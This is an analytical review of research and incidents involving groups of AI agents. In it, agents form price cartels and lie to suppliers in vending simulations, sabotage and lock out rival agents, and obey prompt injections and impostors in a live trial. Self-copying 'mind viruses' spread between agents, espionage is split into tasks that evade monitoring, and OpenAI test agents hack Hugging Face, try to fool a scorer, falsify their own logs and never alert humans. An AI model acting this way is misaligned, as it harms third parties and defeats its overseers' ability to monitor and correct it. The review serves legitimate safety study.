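where V is the value of getting everything, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. V is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music, and the average price is $11, so V is $22. A restaurant with music that charges $12 leaves the customer $10 better off. A cheaper restaurant without music, at $9, leaves the customer $9 worse off. The agent can't find the best deal by looking only at prices, so it has to ask questions.

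Bansal and colleagues tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models from 2024 and 2025 and a few smaller open models. When the market gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the commercial models still beat a rule that simply chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

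When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it found, but this didn't lead to better choices.

All the models also strongly favored the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this bias helps to explain why agents do worse with more choice. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer early and accept it.

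If real shopping agents had this bias, businesses would gain more from replying faster than from lowering prices or improving their food. A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together, though agents might still favor the first offer listed.

Bansal and colleagues also had businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. Some businesses claimed awards they hadn't won, invented satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at other restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions for the agent in ordinary text. In the strongest version, a restaurant disguised its description as an emergency system message saying that its competitors were closed or under investigation. Bansal and colleagues report vulnerabilities across the models they tested.

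A person might also believe that a fake award was real, and the market gave agents no independent way to check. Prompt injection is a different kind of problem, because most people would find it odd for a restaurant's description to contain orders to the reader. An agent that obeys them makes a mistake that its user probably wouldn't.

### Bargaining over real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let agents trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and every employee got a $100 budget. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without checking with them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already had.

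Anthropic ran the same market four times, but only one run counted. In two of the others, it secretly gave each person's agent an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

Opus agents got better deals than Haiku agents. For the same item, they received $2.68 more on average as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

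Anthropic found that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger model did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

The difference would have been hard to notice. The run that counted had 186 deals, or about 5.4 per person, so a gap of around $2.50 per deal would cost someone about $14 of a $100 budget. People may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. The gap could be more serious and easier to see if agents were negotiating rent or a salary.

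Instructions made little difference here. Agents told to bargain aggressively didn't pay less or sell more often. They got about $6 more for the items they sold, but almost all of this came from their users asking for higher prices to begin with. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, one sentence in the instructions changed the results a great deal. This may be because the pricing agents had 300 rounds in which a slight preference for high prices could affect both sellers, while an agent selling a bike made only one deal.

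All the agents in Project Deal ran on Claude models, and all the users were volunteers from the same company. Some asked their agents to be nice because they were dealing with coworkers. Strangers, or companies trying to make money, might use tactics that never came up.

### Competing vending machines

The AI testing company Andon Labs created a more competitive setting, Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade and send money.

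In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a price-fixing cartel with its three rivals, according to Claude World. It also got a 40 percent discount from a supplier after falsely claiming to buy exclusively from them. It withheld refunds and later listed this among its successful strategies.

Anderson reports that Anthropic traced such behavior to training in running a business and training in resisting other agents that try to exploit the model. Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anderson says the behavior then disappeared.

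Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still formed price cartels, though less than earlier models did, but found no other deceptive or power-seeking behavior. Opus 4.8 also made less money. It probably differed from its predecessors in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that its training caused the change.

Removing that training may also have weakened Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several situations where it acts as an agent, such as when it faces prompt injection. An agent that learns to distrust others may be harder to exploit but more willing to exploit them. It would then be difficult to train for the first effect without the second, although there is little evidence for this trade-off.

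Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned in June with Claude Fable 5. The model falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start price fixing. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

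In a simulated vending contest in July, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the version without competitors, a figure some coverage gives as its contest balance. The day after the contest, Anthropic described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models.

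Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, some of which were agreements to fix prices. Breaking a promise to keep prices high is deceptive, but customers pay less as a result, so the number of broken promises is a poor measure of how much harm the agents did. Lies to suppliers and unpaid refunds are clearer cases of harm, because the agent gains directly at the expense of someone it has misled.

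### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also come into conflict without competing for money, if their users want incompatible things. Anthropic tested this by asking three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

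Every model tested quickly assumed that the others were interfering on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other's work, disguised their own programs and locked each other out of the system. In some cases they wrote software that kept attacking the others' work automatically.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining episodes never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. When Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled, they usually did so within two hours.

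In many of the truces, the agents apologized, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. That is the best outcome available, because only the users can decide which language they want. The agents had to work out that they had received conflicting instructions and were not under attack. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did badly because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals.

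The 98 percent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some episodes one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict, and that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. Even a temporary lockout could do serious damage if the program were running a hospital or a payment system.

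Some truces also left users out of the decision. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents ended their fight by holding a tournament to see which language made the program run best, though none of their users had asked them to decide this. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the result and gave up on their users' instructions.

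The conflict also got worse because at least some of the agents had full administrator rights, which let them shut out the others. With narrower permissions, they could still have overwritten each other's work, but they would have had fewer ways to block each other.

### A survey of fifteen risks

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025) simulates 15 ways in which groups of agents can go wrong, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table lists the risks and the paper's own summary of the results, which gives rates for only some of the risks.

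| Type | Risks | Reported results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting incentives | Collusion without an agreement, monopolizing resources, avoiding work, misreporting, exploiting private information | Agents formed coalitions to monopolize cheap computing time in 4 of 6 trials; 50% deceptive reports |
| Group judgment | Following the majority, deferring to authority | Agents deferred to a "senior clinician" in 10 of 10 runs |
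| Rigid organization | Failing to agree, following instructions too strictly, not asking for clarification, poor division of roles, unstable roles | Worst when instructions were only partly clear |
| Structure and communication | Overusing resources, hidden messages, changes in meaning as messages pass along | Change in meaning scored up to 7.3 out of 10 |

The rate of collusion is unclear because the summary gives 3 of 5 trials in one place and 1 in 3 in another, both for prompts that emphasized the agents' personas. The example with the first figure is about sharing computing time, not setting prices.

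These rates are also very imprecise. If agents form a coalition in 4 of 6 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 96 percent. The study is better evidence that these failures can happen than of how often they happen.

Huang and colleagues claim that nobody could predict the failures by examining a single agent, which is too strong for at least one of them. In the clinical test, one agent's prompt told it to project decades of experience, and the others accepted its plan over one based on medical guidelines. A researcher could show both plans to a single agent, with the same claim of seniority attached to the first. If that agent also deferred to seniority, the problem would be how the model responds to authority, whether or not it is in a group.

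Huang and colleagues' finding about warnings is more convincing because it agrees with Garra's. Agents warned not to collude often kept looking for ways to exploit the situation, as long as nothing in the environment stopped them and they still gained from it.

### Whether simulations invite bad behavior

An agent that fixes prices in a game may not do so when it runs a real shop. Vending-Bench scores agents only on money, and no real customer pays too much. Retail Systems reports that the models recognized that the setting was simulated. They may have treated deception as part of the game, as an honest person does when bluffing at poker. Pricing games are also a standard exercise in economics, so a model may have learned from textbooks that sellers do well by keeping prices high.

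Anthropic based the test with three programming languages on behavior it had seen in real use, so something like this conflict has happened at least once outside a test. But Anthropic doesn't describe what happened or say how often, and an experiment built to recreate a rare event will make the event look common. This evidence also doesn't apply to the price-fixing experiments.

The same setup led to a truce in 98 percent of episodes with Mythos 5 but in fewer than half with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so the simulation didn't force the agents to fight to the end. However, a more capable model may be better at recognizing a test, and may behave better for that reason. If so, Mythos 5 could be less peaceful in real work than this result suggests.

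The pricing experiments are less contrived than the vending contest. Fish and colleagues' first prompt only told each pricing agent to maximize long-run profit and avoid unprofitable actions, as an ordinary business might well do. They found similar results when they added random noise, made demand unequal or gave the two firms different pricing agents. They note that companies including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun using generative AI tools for pricing, but they don't show that those tools have raised prices through collusion. Showing that would require evidence from real markets.

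Project Deal largely avoids the objection because people exchanged real goods. It found that better models got better deals, but it doesn't report any cartels. That is only weak evidence against collusion in real markets, since most of the goods were unique and the agents had few direct competitors to collude with.

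## Agents with real tools, watched over days or weeks

Simulated shops and markets don't show how agents behave when their actions have real effects, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Researchers have therefore given agents working accounts and computers and recorded what they did. These studies are more realistic, but their results are harder to interpret because nobody can rerun the same period with one agent removed, and people prompt many of the agents' actions.

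### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a live trial of six agents that began in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messaging services and a memory kept in files. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a server on the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6.

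Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks. Some made ordinary requests, while others impersonated people, applied pressure or tried to exhaust the agents' resources. They found at least ten significant security breaches. The paper presents eleven main cases, including one collaboration that went well. The table shows the other ten.

| What went wrong | Did it need a second agent? |
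| --- | --- |
| Ash disabled its own email program to protect a researcher's secret, but the email stayed on the server | No |
| Agents ran commands for people who weren't their owners, and Ash gave one of them a list of 124 emails | No |
| Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number, then handed over the whole email that contained it | No |
| A researcher's large attachments overloaded the email server | No |
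| Quinn's answers broke off on politically sensitive topics, apparently because of its model's provider | No |
| Ash agreed to delete memories and leave the chat server after a researcher kept rejecting its apologies | No |
| Ash deleted its own files for an impostor who used its owner's name | No |
| Ash emailed a false accusation to its contacts | No |
| Agents started background programs with no end point, and two agents kept replying to each other | Only for the replies |
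| Ash followed rules that a researcher could secretly change, and shared them with another agent | Only for the sharing |

Eight of the ten failures needed only one agent, as did parts of the other two. Many of the failures happened because the agents couldn't reliably tell whose orders to follow. Shapira and colleagues point out that a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, with little to distinguish an owner's order from one in a stranger's email.

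The impostor case shows that an agent's identity check in one channel may not carry over to another. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed that the account still had the researcher's permanent ID and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash no longer had the earlier conversation in its context. There, Ash accepted the display name as proof of identity and obeyed.

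These cases show that the failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for failures and didn't report every attempt that didn't produce one. They also let outsiders talk to the agents, although OpenClaw's security guidelines state that the software isn't meant for use by several people. Ash appears in most of the harmful cases, but the researchers didn't make the same requests to every agent, so the study can't show whether Ash's model was the cause.

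### What the second agent added

One researcher told the agents Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, each time with a thought and a follow-up question. In the February version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues report that the exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. But according to the version on the project's website, which links to the chat logs, the agents wrote to each other for only about an hour on February 8 and then switched off the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going.

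The shorter figure is probably right, since it comes with a date and an account of how the exchange ended. It also makes the case less alarming, because the agents stopped on their own. Even by the earlier figure, the agents used little, about half as much as the single agent in the semiconductor example.

A single agent can also get stuck in an endless loop. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to messages it had already answered. In response to another request, Ash started two monitoring programs that would have run forever.

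Flux had a problem that does depend on a shared channel. It mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code so that the two could compare. Ash worked out what was happening but didn't step in. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

In the more serious case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the Discord server and to keep a link to them in its memory, then added harmful instructions to the document. Ash refused to follow these about half the time, but the researcher reworded them until it complied. Ash removed people from the server and tried to talk other agents into shutting down. It also sent the link to Jarvis without being asked.

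Jarvis now had access to instructions that an attacker controlled, though the paper doesn't describe Jarvis acting on them. The successful collaboration worked similarly. Doug had learned how to download research papers, and the researchers asked it to teach Mira. Doug's first suggestions failed because Mira's machine had no web browser and the paper archive blocked the machine. Mira reported the problems, Doug suggested another address, and the download worked. An agent that accepts useful advice this readily may accept harmful advice too, but a developer who blocked the sharing would also block the useful advice.

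### Agents that resisted or warned each other

Agents passed several of the tests. A researcher asked one agent to post a fake system announcement on a social network, with hidden instructions for the agents that read it. The agent decoded the instructions, recognized an attempt to steal data and refused. In other cases, agents refused to forge an email's sender or to alter stored emails directly.

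A researcher also emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly treated the email as a trick and congratulated each other on Discord. But their check was worthless, because they asked the Discord account that might have been stolen whether it still belonged to their owner, and took its "yes" as proof.

Suppose the agents think there is a 10 percent chance that an impostor controls the account, and they ask it to confirm who they are talking to. The owner and an impostor would both answer yes, so the chance is still 10 percent after the reply. A second agent that relies on the same account adds no evidence. The two agents agree because they trust the same source, which is the problem of correlated errors in voting theory.

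In another case, a researcher asked both agents to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira moved it. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing them both in the same way. Mira agreed and promised to refuse such requests in future.

No researcher had told Doug to give a warning, but the owner had started the exchange by reminding both agents to check their email. Shapira and colleagues also couldn't find the new policy in Mira's memory files. If the agent never saved it, the promise would be gone once the conversation left Mira's context.

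People prompted most of the agents' actions in this trial. OpenClaw lets agents schedule their own work, but these agents rarely did so unless their owners told them to. The trial is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to people and to each other than of what they do when left alone.

### Who writes on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like discussion site where only AI agents may post. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March, according to a Reuters article cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the site's own counts of more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Those counts average about one post for every two agents and four comments per agent, so many of the registered agents must have written little or nothing.

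It is unclear how much of this the agents wrote without human involvement. Moltbook identifies an agent by an API key, a code that works like a password, and doesn't require the agent to name a human operator, so a person with a key could presumably post directly. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) nevertheless describes the site as having no human users. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) is more cautious. It says the agents "may operate autonomously" and warns that the platform raises questions of validity.

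Even a post that an agent did write may not have been its idea. Ash posted a long account on Moltbook of how it had disabled its email program, and praised its own ability to refuse harmful requests. Ash chose the words, but its owner had told it to summarize the previous day and post about it. Someone who saw only the post would probably think it was spontaneous. To measure how often agents post on their own initiative, researchers would need records from the owners' machines as well as from the site.

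The security company Wiz found an exposed Moltbook database that revealed millions of API keys, and described it in a report titled "Hacking Moltbook: The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". Anyone who copied those keys could probably have posted as other people's agents. Agents also exposed information themselves. An agent named Ash published the names of six researchers on Discord and Moltbook without asking them.

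### How ideas spread there

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month. It reports that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of the communities they posted in, and enforced those norms on others. Because the agents weren't randomly assigned to communities, social influence may not be the reason they followed local norms. For example, an owner who likes philosophy may set up an agent that writes about philosophy and send it to a philosophy forum, where it would fit in from the start.

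The models were also trained on a great deal of human online discussion and may be imitating it. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the question of whether posting on Moltbook is social at all or largely an "as-if performance". The difference matters less for safety than it seems to, because an agent that only imitates a persuaded reader can still follow the post's instructions.

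Attention on the site is very unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that the top 10 percent of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes, a greater inequality than in human social networks. A popular post could therefore reach many agents without any of them passing it on.

False claims can spread on Moltbook too, at least on a small scale. After Ash posted about its email program, another agent put it on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. In fact, the researcher who had sent Ash the password had asked it to delete the email. The other agent seems to have based its accusation on Ash's post, which was boastful and incomplete.

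### How a belief moves from one agent to the next

Suppose one agent tells another that the office closes early on Fridays and asks it to let everyone know. The second agent saves this in its memory file. The next day its conversation history is gone, but the harness loads the memory file, and the agent treats the claim as fact. It tells a third agent, which can't see where the claim came from. If the claim is false, restarting the second agent won't remove it.

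A claim can also seem better supported as it spreads. If three agents repeat it, a fourth may count three sources when there is only one. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports that a single persuasive agent can shift many others that start with different beliefs, partly through agents that quote or summarize what it said. It recommends recording the original source of each message. With that record, the fourth agent could see that all three reports came from one source.

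Harmful instructions can follow the same route. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed early on that a malicious prompt could copy itself from one agent to another, much like a computer virus. Whether such a prompt keeps spreading depends on two numbers. If an infected agent passes it on with probability *p* each time it meets a new agent, and it meets *n* new agents, it infects *pn* others on average. The number of infected agents grows if

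*pn* > 1, or *n* > 1/*p*

### Measured spread

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured *p* directly in *Mind Viruses*. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents to pass it on once they adopt it. They had a language model write candidates, tested how well each one spread, and had the model improve the best ones over several generations.

In their first setting, six agents worked together on a programming project. One of them carried the virus in its instructions and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the idea. Some ideas were harmless, such as a passion for protecting whales, and some were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over people.

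The whale idea led a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents to drop their task and start writing software to translate whale calls. The AI supremacy idea spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among Haiku agents. Some of the Gemini agents changed settings so the message would survive a restart, and some discussed "purging" agents that hadn't joined. They sent commands to the cloud service their machine ran on in only 1 of 20 trials. When the infected agent could reach only one colleague, which would then have to persuade the rest, the ideas rarely spread any further.

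The second setting, a chain, is closer to a large open network. Two agents meet, exchange messages and then lose their conversation history, keeping only their files. Each newly infected agent then meets others. In this setting the researchers also tested instructions to take actions, ranging from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's documents.

The location of the saved instructions made a large difference. Of the infected agents, 88 percent had put them in the file that OpenClaw-style agents load as their core instructions, and these passed the virus on 55 percent of the time. The other 12 percent had saved them elsewhere and passed them on only 17 percent of the time, mostly because they never brought the subject up. The average is

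0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 = 0.50

An infected agent would therefore have to meet more than two new agents for the virus to grow. That isn't many, but this value of *p* comes from instructions that the researchers had optimized for this setting, where agents woke up with little else to do.

Ideas changed as agents retold them. In one chain, a message about depending on American technology had become one about depending on the Linux operating system by the later meetings. It kept spreading but no longer promoted any country's dominance. Instructions that agents copied word for word kept their content better.

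The two settings ranked the models differently.

| Model | AI supremacy idea in a programming team | Instructions to act, in a chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Immune | Immune |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Immune | Susceptible |
| GPT-5.4 | Immune | About as susceptible as Haiku |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Susceptible | Susceptible |

Sonnet 4.6 removed the virus from its own instructions and warned the agent it met. GPT-5.4 rejected the harmful idea but not the instructions to act, so a developer who tested only one kind of virus could easily misjudge a model's resistance. Haiku's result in the chain may look worse than it should because the researchers optimized those instructions against it. An independent test of the finding that an Anthropic model resisted best would be useful, since all of this work took place at Anthropic or in its fellowship program.

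### Why the risk looks manageable at present

Papadopoulos and colleagues stopped nearly all infections with the simplest defense, a short paragraph in the agents' instructions that warned of self-spreading ideas. The warning remained effective even when the researchers optimized viruses against agents that had it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the virus.

Warning only some of the agents could stop an outbreak. If each infected agent meets six new agents and *p* is 0.5, it infects three of them on average. If more than two-thirds of the agents carry a warning that always works, it infects fewer than one on average, and the outbreak dies out. This assumes that agents meet at random. An infection could still persist within a cluster of unprotected agents.

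Like other ways of making agents more skeptical, the warning could also stop them from accepting the kind of help Doug gave Mira. A developer should check for this before relying on the warning.

Ordinary conditions slowed the spread too. Agents with work to do often got distracted and forgot to pass the virus on, and agents were more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network. In a small copy of Moltbook that the researchers built, the same optimization method failed to produce a virus that spread through posts. They had moderate success only with Gemini 3 Flash, and only by combining the virus with conventional malicious software. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempted viruses but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

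Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but limited for now. An attacker who controls one agent can often get into the machine it shares with the others, and so doesn't need to persuade them. On a site like Moltbook, flooding the forums with automated posts may be easier. Both arguments would weaken if companies ran many specialized agents on separate machines and an attacker could reach the important ones only through other agents. The researchers also admit that better methods might produce stronger viruses.

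### Influence that is hard to filter

The warning works against messages that an agent can recognize as an attempt to spread something. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller et al., 2026) studies influence that doesn't look like such an attempt. It uses subliminal prompting, in which words or other tokens with no apparent connection to a subject make a model favor it. For example, certain numbers might make a model more likely to name owls as its favorite animal, and a filter that searched messages for mentions of owls would not catch them.

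They biased one agent in a group of six in this way and let the agents communicate. The bias spread to the whole network, weakening as it went but remaining measurable. They found this with two arrangements of who could talk to whom.

This kind of influence is harder to detect than a mind virus but also seems less able to grow. A virus that agents copy word for word can be as strong at the tenth agent as at the first, but a bias that weakens at each step will eventually be too small to matter. Such a bias could still affect a small company's agents, which may be only a few steps apart. Six agents are too few to show how far it would travel in a large network.

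Agents' behavior can shift even if nobody plants anything. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents became more antisocial after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. Repeating the agents' original instructions made this worse. Unlike the successful warning, which names a specific threat, the original instructions may not mention traits such as agreeableness at all. A developer shouldn't assume that reminding agents of their instructions will undo what they pick up from each other.

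### Ordinary businesses

These experiments matter more if many businesses connect their agents, but it is hard to say how many do. Papadopoulos and colleagues call programming agents the most common kind of multi-agent system today, which is consistent with Reid and colleagues' consultations.

Neither of these is a count, and Anthropic's survey doesn't separate groups of agents from single ones. A useful survey would record whether a company's agents message each other, edit the same files or read the same memory. The respondents would have to be people who can check, because managers may not know about groups that nobody planned.

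## Incidents involving many agents, 2025 and 2026

Groups of agents have also acted against real organizations. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used a group of Claude agents for espionage. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Later that month, during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, agents targeted real people and organizations without permission.

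Like the live trial of OpenClaw agents, reports on such incidents can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

### Espionage divided among subagents

Anderson describes how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude in an espionage campaign. Claude split the work into tasks that looked harmless, which Claude subagents then carried out. Neither the subagents' refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring worked as intended, because the harm was visible only when the tasks were viewed together.

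This is a real case of the weakness in the earlier phishing example, where safeguards that check one request at a time miss the harm. It is not evidence that agents go wrong by themselves, because people wanted this harm and built the group to cause it.

The hackers could presumably have split up the work by hand and given each piece to a separate chat, but using agents saved them that labor. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent's actions separately fails against this kind of attack. He adds that the problem is worse for models anyone can download, because refusals are those models' main safeguard.

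### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone.

On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and outside researchers published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside researchers came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the researchers learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment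 and read from about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact their text.

Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could break into the software through the specified weakness. On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help on an internal service the agents shared. Other agents found the message and replied. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model.

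The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task and could have had perfect scores immediately, but they held off submitting the flags. They had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it.

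That search led them to Hugging Face. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked online and posted them for the others. The next day, agents extracted data from the company's servers and then began running their own commands there. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

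Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12 for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. By then, the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On June 27, for example, OpenAI's security staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using an earlier message board, and advised that the test could continue. That board was erased when OpenAI replaced the shared service on July 6 after an outage, but the agents had a new one two days later.

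### Why the agents joined

OpenAI describes the motive as ordinary cheating, in which agents looked online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had language models label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. They found that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked, though an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
| --- | --- |
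| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or records were for about 30 percent. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since a record of an earlier attempt might contain both a solution and clues about scoring. The labels are also rough, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the analysis and the investigators didn't have time to check this part carefully.

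The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and did not take part. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a fourth objected that this would be social engineering.

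None of the agents alerted a person. The investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, though they hadn't looked for one. Others treated the message board as the authority to report to.

The remark about peers has attracted attention because it sounds like a person giving in to a crowd. But it comes from one agent, and only 21 of the 100 agents in the table mentioned helping the group. The table covers only reasons for joining, however, and an agent may join to learn about the scorer and still use its peers' behavior to dismiss a doubt.

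### What the group added

The clearest effect of working as a group was that the agents became more capable. An agent stops running once it submits an answer, so it can't see how the scoring works. Some agents in the group arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after they themselves had finished. A single agent could not have done this for itself, however long it ran.

The experiments required agents that were willing to risk their own tasks. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for others with little budget left and pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin their chances of success. One recruit first tried to delay its experiment by two hours, but apparently went ahead after another agent told it that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds".

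Although the group was decentralized, some agents also began acting as orchestrators, creating a hierarchy that nobody had designed. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then sent out about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

At least a dozen agents worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and nearly a hundred quickly copied the results. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, and all of these entries were apparently small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

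It is unknown how much more the agents achieved than they would have with the same amount of computation but no communication. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones, but they ran no comparison. They also say that coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. One agent, for instance, announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Not every step required a group. In May, during training, an agent used a leaked Hugging Face credential while looking for a missing file.

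It is harder to tell whether the group made its members behave worse. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support him, because they show that the board mostly attracted agents that were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. If that figure counts each task once, the agents discussed at most 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved.

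However, this doesn't explain the attack on July 11. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. These agents were already cheating, but most had not been attacking an outside company. Participation rose from about 20 percent after one agent demonstrated a method that worked.

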